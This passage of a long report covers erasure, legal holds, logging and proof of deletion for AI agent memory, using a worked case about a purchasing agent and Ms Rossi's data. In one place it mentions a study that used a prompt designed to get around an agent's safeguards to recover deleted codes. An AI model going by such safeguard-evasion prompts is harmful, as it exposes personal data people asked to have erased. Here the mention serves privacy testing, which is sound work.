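The right to restriction applies in four situations: the person disputes the data's accuracy, has objected to the processing and is waiting for a decision, needs the data for their own legal claim, or wants unlawfully processed data restricted rather than erased. A company's need to preserve evidence for its own lawsuit is not one of them, so the company still needs the legal-claims exception to justify keeping the data.

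But restriction is a good model for how to keep them. The EDPB criticises companies that lawfully refuse erasure and then leave the data open to misuse by staff, and it names restriction and segregation as suitable safeguards. It also suggests restricting data while a company decides whether to grant an erasure request. For agent memory, this means deleting the entry from live memory but keeping a copy that the agent cannot read, which a US hold also allows.

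#### What OpenAI argued, and what the court answered

The US court in the dispute over ChatGPT's logs never decided how European law applied. In January 2025, OpenAI told Magistrate Judge Wang that "numerous privacy laws and regulations throughout the country and the world" provided for deletion requests. Wang quoted part of this phrase in her order of 13 May but still told OpenAI to preserve the logs. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, took this to mean that discovery outweighed those laws. The order had that effect in practice, but Wang did not analyse any particular privacy law.

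OpenAI gave the judge little European law to analyse. In a letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) objected that the order made it disregard "legal, contractual, regulatory, and ethical commitments", without naming the GDPR. In its brief of 23 May, OpenAI (2025) argued that its users' privacy outweighed the publishers' speculative need for the data. In its June objection, OpenAI (2025) called the order disproportionate under US rules. Neither the brief nor the objection lists any European law among its authorities.

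The judges answered OpenAI's arguments. Wang's second order dealt with relevance and proportionality, not European law. Bloomberg Tax's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that she told a hearing on 27 May that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever". District Judge Stein then found that OpenAI had not met the high bar for overturning the order. *OpenAI must continue retaining ChatGPT conversation logs, US judge affirms* (Rubenfeld and Whitford, 2025) reports that he also said the challenge might be premature because the two sides were working on a solution.

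In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that US courts can order disclosure even when a foreign law forbids it. In deciding whether to do so, a court should consider how important and specific the request is, where the information originated, whether other evidence would suffice, and which national interests are at stake. OpenAI could have argued that European chats originated abroad and that it had billions of other chats to offer.

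The order would also have been hard to defend under the GDPR. OpenAI told the court that, by the publishers' own estimate, only 0.006% of the data might be relevant. A European regulator could have used that figure to argue that keeping everything was unnecessary. The best response is that deleted chats might differ from retained ones, as Wang feared. But it would have been awkward for OpenAI to say this in Europe after arguing the opposite in New York.

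In its public statement, OpenAI did not directly answer whether the order violated the GDPR, but wrote that it was complying "because we must follow the law". The October agreement then released most of the European data from the preservation requirement. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* attributes this to privacy compliance, though the agreement gives no reason. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York approved a list of web domains whose chats OpenAI must still preserve, which includes a Spanish domain, tramitesenandalucia.es. Preserving the chats of selected accounts is easier to justify as necessary than preserving everyone's.

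The order also affected companies that built agents on OpenAI's models, because it covered OpenAI's API. In the summer of 2025, a European company whose agent used the API without zero data retention could not truthfully have told someone that every copy of their data had been deleted.

### Sending the evidence to the United States

Different rules apply to preserving data in the EU for a US lawsuit and to sending the data to lawyers in the United States. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order to transfer or disclose personal data can be recognised or enforced only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. A company that only preserves its data in the EU does not trigger this provision.

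Article 48 leaves the GDPR's other grounds for transfer intact. Article 49 allows transfers that are necessary for legal claims. Under the Board's 2018 guidelines, this can cover US pretrial discovery, but the transfers must be occasional, and the mere possibility of a future lawsuit is not enough. The company should send anonymous data if that would do, otherwise data with names replaced by codes, and identifiable data only if it must.

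The purchasing company could therefore give the supplier's lawyers the entries about the disputed payment, but not its agent's entire memory. If the US court demanded more, the company might face sanctions there for withholding data or a fine in Europe for sending them. It should raise the conflict early, name the articles involved and propose a narrower production.

### Ms Rossi's request, item by item

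Suppose Ms Rossi writes to the purchasing company on 20 April, after the supplier has threatened to sue, and asks it to erase everything its agent remembers about her. The company has already preserved a copy of the agent's memory for the lawsuit. The table includes two notes the agent wrote about her. One records when she likes to take calls, and the other wrongly records that she confirmed the new bank details.

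| Item | In the systems the agent or staff use | In restricted storage |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's email naming her | Remove it from the agent's reach | Keep it if tax or company law requires, or if it bears on the dispute |
| The agent's summary of that email | Delete it, or remove what identifies her | Keep it if it bears on the dispute |
| The embedding of the summary | Delete it with the summary | Keep it only if the agent's search results are in dispute |
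| "Ms Rossi prefers calls before noon" | Delete it | Do not keep it |
| "Ms Rossi confirmed the new bank details" | Delete or correct it | Keep it, marked as false |
| The false account number | Correct it, whatever she asks | Keep it as evidence |
| Paolo's Copilot memory that he deals with her | Delete it | Keep it only if his dealings with her are in dispute |
| Log entries naming her | Replace her name with a code where possible | Keep the originals that concern the payment |

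The false account number by itself is probably not Ms Rossi's personal data, so her request does not cover it. The note about her preferred hours is her personal data, and the company has little reason to keep it after she objects. The legal hold doesn't require the company to keep the note, because it has nothing to do with the payment.

The note that she confirmed the bank details is the hardest item. It could damage her reputation with her employer and lead the agent to trust the false number again, but it may also be the best explanation of why the agent paid the wrong account. She is entitled to have it corrected wherever the agent or staff might rely on it, but the company has a strong case for keeping the original wording for the lawsuit. The company should attach her denial to the preserved copy so that later readers don't take the note as proof against her.

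The company copied the whole store in April because it couldn't yet tell which entries mattered. It can restrict that copy while its lawyers sort through it, but it has no good basis for keeping the irrelevant notes about Ms Rossi until the lawsuit ends. Before deleting anything from the copy, it should tell the supplier's lawyers what it plans to delete, because they might otherwise accuse it of destroying evidence.

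The company has until 20 May to reply, unless it properly extends the deadline. It should tell Ms Rossi what it has deleted, what kinds of data it is keeping and why, and how she can complain. Because it is keeping some data, it would be false for the company to tell her only that "we have deleted your data". The company also has to instruct its vendors to delete their copies, and it has to notify anyone else who received the data.

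If she had asked for erasure in February, before the false invoice arrived, the company could have deleted all the agent's notes about her, keeping only the documents the law required. Once the lawsuit and any appeals are over, the company will no longer need most of the preserved copies for legal claims and must delete them without waiting for her to ask again, although tax law may require it to keep the invoice longer.

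## Does deleting a memory remove the information?

If the purchasing company grants Ms Rossi's request and deletes the supplier's email that names her, the information usually remains in other items that the agent's software has already made from the email. In several experiments, researchers deleted an original and then recovered the information from what was left.

### Where the information survives

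The summary of the email and its embedding are still in the store, and a later weekly note may repeat part of the summary. If an employee asked the agent whom to call about an invoice, the agent named her, and the application may have saved that answer. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a claim in a user's profile can stay active after the interaction that supported it is gone.

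An agent restricted to recent messages can still reveal information from older ones. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026), a model could see only the last five messages of a conversation. The user had given their location in the first message, which the model could no longer see when it wrote the eighth. Its reply still contained information about the location because the model could see an earlier reply that drew on the first message.

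Deleted text can also survive in storage. A database may mark the space of a deleted row as free without overwriting it, and a search index may only flag an embedding as deleted. Ding and colleagues describe this kind of deletion as an edit to retrieval, not an erasure. After Ameur and colleagues deleted the messages containing their 35 planted secrets, the database file still contained all 35. They also reversed the deletions in the search index and then picked the right secret out of 100 candidates in 26 cases.

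The researchers ran a smaller test on mem0, an open-source memory layer, which wrote 11 memories from six user messages. They searched for memories on the topics to be forgotten and deleted all three matches. None of the remaining memories mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in mem0's files, partly because mem0 copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

### Asking the agent to forget

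Many people will just tell an agent to forget something. In one of Ohrimenko's examples, a user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, but it reappeared in the next exchange. In another, a user deleted a saved memory from Copilot. Copilot said it would not retain the information, then referred to it again because the fact was still in the chat history. In Gemini, deleting individual prompts left behind replies that depended on them. These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often the problem occurs, and the products may have changed since.

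Ohrimenko also measured the problem with two small OpenAI models that kept their conversation history. Each model received made-up facts about a person, was told to remove one, and then had to answer a question about it. Both models answered every question correctly before the request, and they still answered 96% and 98.5% correctly after it. With a second set of facts, about fictional authors, one model's accuracy rose from 89% to 95% after the request. Ohrimenko suggests that the request repeated the fact and put it closer to the question. Software that stores every message would also store the request "forget that Ms Rossi prefers calls before noon", which adds another record of her preference.

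Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested six memory systems, along with models that received the whole conversation. They wrote 135 forget requests into 50 long synthetic conversations. Each conversation had a control version with small talk in place of the requests, so a system earned no credit for "forgetting" a fact it had never stored. To pass, a system had to stop revealing the fact, even when asked trick questions, but keep unrelated facts and still be able to learn similar ones.

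No system passed more than 1.5% of the requests, and most passed none. One wrong answer was enough to fail a request, so the separate scores are more informative. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna as the underlying model, mem0 had forgotten the fact only 8.5% of the time when asked about it directly. LangMem did best of the six at 37.9%, but it also deleted facts it hadn't been asked to remove, such as a user's street address. Some systems have no way to act on a forget request and store it like any other message.

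Replacing a fact worked much better than removing one. On the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time, but the old value often reappeared in answers to trick questions. So if Ms Rossi asks for a correction, a correct answer from the agent afterwards is weak evidence that the wrong entry is gone.

### Deleting the original but not its copies

A deletion command doesn't depend on the model understanding a request, but it may not delete every copy. In a study published by Workday, a business software company, Chen and colleagues planted random codes such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in long chat histories and had a model reduce each session to key facts. They tried five ways of handling a deletion request, then questioned the agent directly, indirectly and with a prompt designed to get around its safeguards. The table shows how often they recovered the exact code.

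| What they deleted | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 20% |
| The code in the original messages | 21% | 22% |
| The code in the originals, then rewrote the summaries | 0% | 0% |
| The code in both the originals and the summaries | 0% | 0% |
| The code everywhere, leaving a redaction mark | 0% | 0% |

Deleting only the original made no measurable difference. The rates were no higher than about 20% because the summaries had already dropped most of the codes. When Gemma's memory held only original messages, the researchers recovered 79% of the codes before deletion and none afterwards. Summarising therefore left fewer codes to find, but deleting the original alone did not remove those that remained. This part of the study used only 50 chat histories and counted only exact matches, so it would have missed paraphrases, the form that most information about Ms Rossi would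 take.

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in pairs to rule out guessing. One agent received a secret code, its software built a summary, and the researchers deleted the original message. A comparison agent went through the same steps without receiving the code. A single direct question to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, recovered the code in 68% of 200 cases. The rate was 64% in another 200 cases built from different templates and vocabulary. None of the comparison agents produced the code.

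These rates are much higher than the 20% in the Workday study, probably because the "summaries" were the original messages joined word for word, so they always contained the code. A model writing a real summary might leave it out. The experiment is good evidence that an agent will use a surviving copy, but it can't show how often commercial software leaves one.

In a second experiment, the complete code no longer appeared anywhere in memory, so a search for it would have found nothing. Its three parts were in separate records, along with a public rule for combining them. Three models reassembled the code in 62% to 99% of cases. When one part was missing, they never recovered the whole code, but they still revealed each of the other two parts in at least 66% of cases.

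#### Can a test put the information back?

An agent that reveals deleted information may also save its answer as a new memory. Saleh and colleagues tested the effect of this by letting some agents save the recovered code, blocking others from saving it, and asking for it again in a fresh session. Among the cases where Qwen had recovered the code the first time, saving it raised later recall from 64 to 76 of 76 cases in one set and from 58 to 69 of 75 in the other. The effect was small or inconsistent in the other two models.

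A filter that blocked the exact code from entering memory prevented new copies, but the agent could still answer from the old summary. The company therefore has to remove the existing copies even if it blocks new ones. An employee who asks the purchasing agent what it knows about Ms Rossi could also create a new memory of her, so the company should turn off memory writing during such a test or run the test on a copy of the memory store.

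### Deletion by provenance graph

Saleh and colleagues could no longer recover the code after they removed or rebuilt every summary made from the deleted message. Doing this requires a record of each item's provenance, meaning where it came from. A provenance graph stores that record as arrows from each item to everything the software wrote while that item was in the model's context.

Ohrimenko built a system called DeLLM that keeps such a graph for conversations. If context⁻¹(m) is the set of messages that the model wrote with message m in view, then the messages to delete are

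Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′) for every m′ in context⁻¹(m)

The set contains m, everything the model wrote with m in view, everything it wrote with those messages in view, and so on. DeLLM deletes all of them. Ohrimenko proposes that a system with summaries could instead regenerate each affected summary from its remaining sources. For an agent's memory, the procedure would be:

1. Whenever the agent writes an item, record as its parents all the items the model could see.
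2. When a deletion request arrives, find every source item it covers.
3. Follow the arrows from those sources to all their descendants.
4. Delete the sources, along with any descendants that have no surviving parents.
5. Delete the other descendants too, and have the model write them again from their surviving parents, starting with the oldest.
6. Compute new embeddings for the rewritten items and remove the old ones from the search index.

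Suppose the purchasing agent's memory contains these six items.

| Item | Content | Parents | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The supplier's email, in which Ms Rossi asks for calls before noon | None | Deleted |
| B | A notice that an order will arrive on 14 May | None | Kept |
| C | The summary of the email | A | Deleted |
| D | The embedding of the summary | C | Deleted |
| E | "Call Ms Rossi before noon. Order due 14 May." | B, C | Rewritten as "Order due 14 May." |
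| F | A reminder to book warehouse staff for 14 May | B | Kept |

The arrows lead from the email (A) to its summary (C), and from there to the embedding (D) and the weekly note (E). The agent wrote the note from the summary without seeing the email, so software that checked only the email's direct descendants would miss the note. The note also depends on the delivery notice (B), which has nothing to do with Ms Rossi. Deleting the note would lose a useful reminder, and leaving it unchanged would keep her name, so the software rewrites it from the delivery notice. This works only if the notice still exists, which it may not if the company let its software extract facts without storing the raw events.

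In tests with the made-up personal facts, DeLLM reduced correct answers about the deleted fact from 100% to 2.5%, while models with no memory scored 1% to 1.7%. Accuracy on the facts meant to be kept was 100%. Ohrimenko compared this with deleting every message whose wording was similar enough to the request. To match DeLLM's deletion rate, that method had to remove so much that accuracy on the facts meant to be kept fell to about 26%.

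The graph cannot connect two statements that arrived separately. A user might write "I live in Paris" and later mention running beside the Seine. The second message also reveals the city, but no arrow leads to that message because the model did not write it. If the supplier sent three emails naming Ms Rossi, the company has to find all three in step 2.

### When a summary also rests on items that should stay

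Rewriting one weekly note is cheap, but in a busy store a single deletion can affect most of what the agent has written. Ameur and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If a memory rests on f source messages, and people ask to delete a random share p of all messages, the memory survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)^f

If people delete 1% of messages, and each deletion also removes every note or summary based on that message, a note based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, compared with 37% for a summary based on 100. When an agent reads old summaries while writing new ones, each new summary also depends on all the old sources, so the number of sources per summary grows quickly.

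In the largest test, a model summarised whole sessions while looking back at earlier memories, and each derived memory depended on about 180 messages on average. Deleting 1% of the messages removed 73% of the derived memories. When the same model took notes on four messages at a time without looking back, deleting 1% removed only 3.8%.

With session summaries, losing these memories cut the score for how closely the agent's answers matched the correct ones from 27.8 to 13.8. Rewriting 169 sessions from the surviving messages took 19 minutes on one graphics processor and brought the score back to 27.9. The short notes scored higher before deletion, at 31.8, and lost only about one point. This gives a developer who expects deletion requests good reason to prefer short notes. But the short notes copied more of the secrets word for word, so missing a note during deletion is riskier.

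Recording fewer parents for each memory reduces the number of memories that a deletion removes, but some of the deleted information may survive. When Ameur and colleagues recorded only the three items whose embeddings were most similar to the new memory, deletion removed far fewer memories, but the topic of 13 of the 71 deleted secrets survived in the session summaries. No topics survived when they recorded everything in the model's context.

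Another approach is to count how many items support each entry and delete the entry only when none are left. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use such counts in *Agentic Unlearning* to protect entries that several memories share. This makes sense for an entry that records only the supplier's name, since many other emails support it. It would fail for the weekly note, because the delivery notice would still support the note and Ms Rossi's name would stay in it. Text that mixes several sources, as this note does, needs to be rewritten instead.

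Recording every visible item also leads the software to delete more than data protection law requires. A note about warehouse staff isn't Ms Rossi's personal data just because her email was in view when the agent wrote it. Ohrimenko suggests showing users everything the system plans to remove and asking for confirmation. The purchasing company could similarly have someone check the list of descendants. That is practical for a few dozen notes about one supplier, although they may miss an indirect reference. With thousands of notes, automatic rewriting is probably safer and cheaper.

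### When the information is also in the model's weights

Deleting information from an agent's memory does not help if the model also learned it in training and can write it back. Wang and colleagues call this "backflow". Their method first blocks the targeted memories from retrieval and removes what the software derived from them. It then retrains the model to respond to the targeted questions much as an untrained model would, while still training it on the correct answers to other questions.

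One experiment tested this on an 8-billion-parameter medical model with an external memory, using sets of exam questions. For one set of 100 questions, the memory system's accuracy fell from 78% to 14% on those it was supposed to forget and rose from 54% to 56% on those it was supposed to keep.

Another test measured how well an attacker could tell from the model's behaviour which questions had been in its training data. A score of 0.5 means that the attacker can do no better than guess. The original model scored 0.637. Cleaning only the memory reduced the score to 0.621, changing only the weights to 0.583, and doing both to 0.552.

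These results favour treating both, but the comparison is less informative for personal data. After the full treatment, the model still answered 73% of the targeted exam questions correctly. It may have worked out those answers from general medical knowledge, but it couldn't work out Ms Rossi's phone preferences that way. If the company's provider never trains on its data, the company only has to clean the memory. Otherwise, it also has to ask what the provider can remove from the model, because the company can't retrain the model itself.

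### What would count as proof of deletion?

An agent's failure to answer a question is poor evidence that the information is gone. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) hid 456 secrets in long conversations. The conversations also contained ordinary messages that never stated a secret but let a reader work it out by combining them. The researchers deleted the messages that stated each secret and everything derived from those messages.

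In one setup, the agent could then answer only 17% of questions about the secrets using its own search. Given the relevant surviving records, the same model answered 99%. Across all the systems, this second rate ranged from 85% to 99%. The researchers already knew which records to provide, so an outsider would have a harder time finding them. But a different search method, or an employee browsing the store, could find records that the agent missed.

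Even deleting ten more messages per secret, chosen by a model from 20 search results, left 39% to 76% of the secrets recoverable. A company could therefore delete every message that names Ms Rossi and still hold enough scattered detail to identify her.

A test can also miss an answer that the agent gives. Saleh and colleagues found that two models officially scored zero because the instructions specified one answer format and the scoring program checked for another. In one set of 104 cases, one model's replies contained the secret code 77 times and the other's 78 times.

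Questioning an agent can prove that deletion failed, provided a matched control rules out guessing, but it can't prove that deletion succeeded. This limit is serious for commercial products because outsiders can question ChatGPT or Copilot but can't inspect the provider's database files, backups or internal logs. The experiments that measured deletion rates all used research setups or software that the researchers ran themselves, so their percentages are not estimates for any commercial service.

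Ameur and colleagues propose a much stronger standard. Suppose that after the deletion someone obtains every file the system ever stored, including old backups, and its current encryption keys. The deletion succeeded if that person can learn nothing about the deleted item or anything derived from it. They built a system that meets this standard by making each memory's encryption key depend on the keys of the memories it was derived from. Destroying the email's key would also make every copy of the summary and the weekly note unreadable.

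When a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the memories, an attacker with all the files and current keys recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion. Destroying only the original message's key still left 67 recoverable, because the derived memories had separate keys. When the keys were linked, the attacker recovered none. Even this standard of deletion doesn't cover the model's weights, other messages that repeat the information, or copies that left the system before the deletion request.

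A company with ordinary software can't offer a mathematical proof, but it could assemble good evidence:

- a list of every place that holds agent memory, including vendors' systems and backups
- the provenance graph for the deleted item, showing what happened to each descendant
- a search of the raw files and the history tables as well as the live memory
- a test with an invented contact, comparing a store that received and deleted the contact's details with one that never had them
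- a list of what remains and why, such as a copy preserved for a lawsuit

The company has to rely on the vendor's statement or an independent inspection to confirm that data on the vendor's servers has been deleted. It should also check that its deletion records identify items by number, because an entry such as "deleted: Ms Rossi prefers calls before noon" would preserve the information she asked the company to erase.

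## What must a company be able to show auditors and prosecutors?

A company that can prove it deleted Ms Rossi's details may still have to explain, months later, why its agent paid the wrong account. In December 2026, US prosecutors received instructions on how to judge such explanations. From December 2027, EU law will require logs from some AI systems. Auditors already check companies against voluntary standards.

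### The Justice Department's December memo

On 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche sent federal prosecutors a nine-page memo on how to judge the compliance programmes of companies that use AI. A compliance programme is the controls a company uses to prevent and detect crime by its own people. The guidance covers companies that develop, deploy or use AI, according to the US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance* (2026).

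The Justice Department now writes "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", after President Trump ordered the change across federal agencies in September. Goudsward (2026), in *US Justice Dept tells staff to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reported that staff must use the new term in most circumstances, including in court filings when appropriate. The memo ties the term to an existing legal definition of AI, although the name suggests only the most powerful systems. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, points out that this definition is broad enough to cover many ordinary business tools. An agent that handles invoices would almost certainly qualify.

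Blanche wants prosecutors to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its AI system did and of what people did around it, including their instructions, decisions and actions, and any warnings. The memo's sample questions include whether independent personnel can rebuild an agent's actions across different systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. If the company chose zero data retention, prosecutors should also ask whether that was reasonable given the risks and whether the company kept other evidence.

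Suppose the false bank account belonged to someone under US sanctions, and the purchasing company's payment passed through a bank in New York. Violating US sanctions is generally a crime only if done wilfully, so prosecutors would want to know what people at the company knew and what they had told the agent to do.

| What prosecutors would ask about | Evidence the company would need |
|---|---|
| Human instructions | The agent's instruction file as it stood on 3 March, and anything employees told it in chats |
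| Human decisions | Who allowed the agent to pay invoices without approval, and up to what amount |
| Warnings | Any alert about the changed bank details, and who saw it |
| Human actions | What employees did after the alert |
| What the agent did | The invoice it read, the memory entries it wrote and retrieved, and the payment it ordered |

Agent memory belongs in the last row, but it can also contain evidence of human instructions. Paolo might have told the agent in February to stop asking him to confirm changes to supplier details. If the company no longer has that chat, the only trace may be a memory entry such as "no confirmation needed for supplier changes". Prosecutors would then need to know whether Paolo gave that instruction or the agent inferred it from his habit of approving everything. The entry's wording doesn't show which, but a record of its source would.

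#### Poor records are not a crime in themselves

The memo does not change the definition of any crime. A company is not criminally liable just because its AI system behaves unexpectedly, but handing a task to the system does not protect anyone from liability. Prosecutors must still show that the people responsible had the state of mind the offence requires. For some offences, wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding learning the truth, is enough.

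Prosecutors can therefore find that a company's controls were poor without proving a crime. Robinson notes limited exceptions, such as the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks and some other financial firms to run anti-money-laundering programmes. The department can also bring civil cases, for example under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government.

A company can get credit for a sensible programme even if it failed to prevent misconduct. According to the memo quoted in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), detecting misconduct can "strongly support" a finding that the programme worked when it leads the company to correct the problem promptly and report itself. Technical permissions and an instruction to "follow the law" are not enough by themselves. The purchasing company would have to show who supervised the agent and why its controls were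 suited to paying invoices.

#### How much force the memo has

The memo creates no new legal obligations. It does not require any particular technology, testing method, record-keeping procedure or compliance structure, and the US Department of Justice disclaims any role as a "general regulator" of AI. The department's task force may revise the guidance as the technology changes. The memo supplements the department's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, which are internal guidance and give companies no rights they can enforce in court, so a company could not sue if a prosecutor ignored its good logs.

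A company that wants leniency has good reason to follow the memo anyway. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* describes what the department already expects from companies seeking favourable treatment under its 2026 policy, including keeping business records and analysing the root cause of any misconduct. A company can't find the root cause of the wrong payment if its software has overwritten the memory entry that led to it.

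Deleting evidence is much more serious once an investigation has begun. Federal law makes it a crime to destroy records in order to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not started yet. An administrator who learns of an investigation should therefore pause the agent's automatic deletion, as they would for a civil lawsuit.

Prosecutors have had no time to apply the memo, so nobody knows how strictly they will read "reliable account". Robinson suggests watching how they treat retention choices that a company made to comply with privacy law. The purchasing company deleted several notes about Ms Rossi for that reason. A dated record of her request, the kinds of entries it deleted and its reasons for keeping the rest would put the company in a much better position than an explanation written after the prosecutors called.

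### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its logging duties cover only high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify risks and substantial modifications, to monitor the system after its sale, and to monitor its daily operation.

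The Act divides responsibility for the logs between the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must build the logging capability and, where relevant, explain to deployers how to collect, store and interpret the logs. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the provider must also keep any logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for logs under the deployer's control. Financial institutions keep their logs with the documentation that financial law already requires.

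These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment, the National Law Review reports. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 12, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

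#### Does memory count as an event?

The purchasing agent is probably not high-risk, because buying supplies is not on the Act's list. But suppose the company also uses an agent to screen job applicants, which is on the list. The agent notes that the warehouse manager prefers people without career breaks, and from then on it ranks parents who took leave below other applicants.

Article 12 does not mention memory. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. A company could argue that the Act requires it to log events, and that the contents of a memory store are a state, not an event. It could also point out that the Act lists in detail what to log only for certain biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces against a database. Their logs must identify the database searched and the input that produced a match.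 The drafters could have required similar detail for every high-risk system but did not.

But saving the note about career breaks is an event, and so is retrieving it to rank an applicant. Both are relevant to identifying a risk to fundamental rights, which is one of the log's purposes. If the log showed only that the agent received an application and returned a low score, nobody could tell that a note written weeks earlier had affected the result. The better reading is that a high-risk system must be able to log the memory changes and retrievals that could affect its decisions, but need not save the whole memory store every time.

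The log must also make the note's content recoverable. An entry such as "retrieved memory 4,812" doesn't show what the note said if the software has since rewritten it. The company could log the text itself or keep the version the number refers to. The six-month minimum applies to the logs, so a company that logs only numbers might meet the retention period and still be unable to explain the ranking.

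An ordinary memory update is harder to classify as a "substantial modification". Under the Act, that means a change that the provider did not plan in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. A provider that sells an agent with memory has presumably planned for it to take notes. But if the notes turned a tool for scheduling interviews into one that ranks candidates, its purpose would have changed, and the log should help the company notice.

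#### When logs contain personal data

Both six-month minimums apply unless other EU or national law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. This looks circular, because the GDPR lets a company refuse erasure if EU law obliges it to keep the data, while the AI Act's obligation to keep the data has an exception for data protection law.

A company can sensibly reconcile them by treating the logging duty as a reason to keep only what the log needs for its purpose. If a rejected applicant asks for erasure after two months, the company can keep the entries that show how the agent ranked her. It should replace her name with a code where possible and remove unrelated details, such as her remark that she was moving house. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* treats the six months as a legal baseline for setting retention schedules. A company that keeps the logs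 longer should be able to give a reason, such as that applicants still have time to bring a discrimination claim.

The AI Act's minimum retention period is a duty under EU law, so unlike a US legal hold, it can support the GDPR's legal-obligation exception to erasure. But a company cannot cite that minimum to refuse erasure until the postponed dates when it takes effect.

Six months is also short for many investigations. A company could delete a 3 March log in early September unless the log is under a legal hold or the system's purpose calls for a longer period. Other rules may require longer retention, as securities law does for brokerages.

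### What auditors check now

Companies often have to satisfy auditors long before they deal with a prosecutor. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI systems, and independent bodies certify organisations against it. One of its controls requires an organisation to decide at which stages of an AI system's life to record event logs, which must at least cover the period when the system is in use. Another requires a documented process for recording where the system's data came from. An organisation can exclude a control if it justifies doing so.

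The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants maintains SOC 2, a widely used framework for security audits. An accounting firm examines a company's controls against the framework's criteria. For a Type 2 report, the firm tests whether the controls were well designed and whether they worked over a period of months. The security criteria cover how the company monitors its systems for anomalies and how it authorises, tests and documents changes to software and data.

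Neither framework sets a fixed retention period for agent memory. The standards are flexible, so an audit depends largely on what the company has promised to do. If its policy is to log every memory change, an auditor can pick a sample of entries and ask for the matching log records. The auditor may never check memory if the company's policy doesn't mention it.

Change control doesn't suit agents well. When a programmer changes the rule for approving payments, a SOC 2 auditor will expect to see who authorised the change. A new entry in an agent's memory can also alter how payments are approved, without anyone authorising it. A company could require approval for entries that affect money or access, and let the agent save routine notes freely as long as the software logs them.

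A certificate is useful evidence that the company took its controls seriously, but it does not explain a particular payment. A vendor's SOC 2 report helps even less, because it covers the vendor's controls, not the instructions the company gave its agent. The Justice Department asks whether a compliance programme works in practice, so the company would still need the records from 3 March.

### Zero data retention

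Under zero data retention, a model provider does not store the prompt or the answer after responding. Exceptions vary by provider and service, and some contracts still let the provider keep some data.

The arrangement has advantages. Nobody can steal, subpoena or misuse a prompt that the provider no longer has, and the provider probably can't train on it. The provider also has less to delete when someone like Ms Rossi asks for her data to be erased. The order that made OpenAI preserve users' chats did not cover API customers with zero data retention. For a company that sends medical notes or trade secrets to a model, this may be the most responsible choice.

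When a company has to explain a wrong payment, nobody can say which instructions and memory entries the model received unless the provider or the company kept the prompt. Running the task again is no substitute for that record, especially if the provider has since replaced the model.

This problem is avoidable because zero data retention limits only what the provider keeps. The purchasing company can save the prompts, answers, tool calls and retrieved memories in its own systems, which is probably the best arrangement for an agent that spends money. The company is then responsible for securing those records and deleting them on time. It may still lack information that the provider generated but never returned, such as the result of an internal safety check.

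Whether zero data retention is reasonable should therefore depend on the task, what other records the company kept, and when it made the choice. A company that uses a model to polish advertising copy can do without the prompts, but one that lets an agent pay invoices and keeps only the bank statements will find that choice much harder to defend. Switching to zero data retention just after a prosecutor's first letter would look like an attempt to get rid of evidence.

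#### Why memory makes it hard to keep nothing

Zero data retention suits systems that treat each request separately. Internet & Technology Law explains that agents work differently, because each step uses the results of earlier ones and recovering from an error requires a record of what the agent already tried. If an agent has to wait for a manager's approval, something must store the state of the task for minutes or hours. Internet & Technology Law therefore expects zero data retention to become less workable as companies adopt agents.

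An agent can have memory while its provider retains nothing, if the company stores that memory on its own servers. The application sends the relevant entries with each request, and the provider discards them after answering. A provider that hosts the memory is storing something derived from the customer's data, even if it deletes the original prompts.

The worst arrangement for accountability is to discard the prompts and keep only the memory made from them. The company would have a note that "Ms Rossi confirmed the new bank details" and no way to find out where it came from. It would still owe her a response because it holds her personal data, but it would lack the evidence to give prosecutors a reliable account.

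Internet & Technology Law warns that many vendors have not updated their standard terms for persistent memory, so a product may have it even if the contract does not mention it. Before relying on a promise of zero data retention, the company should ask the vendor in writing whether the promise covers summaries, extracted facts, embeddings and backups. It should also negotiate a right to check what the vendor has stored.

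## Can memory be reliable evidence and still be erased?

An agent's live memory is weak evidence by itself. A model wrote it, software may have rewritten it since, and it does not show which entries influenced a decision. A company can make it far more reliable by keeping other records alongside it, but those records also contain personal data that the company may have to erase.

### What a memory entry can prove

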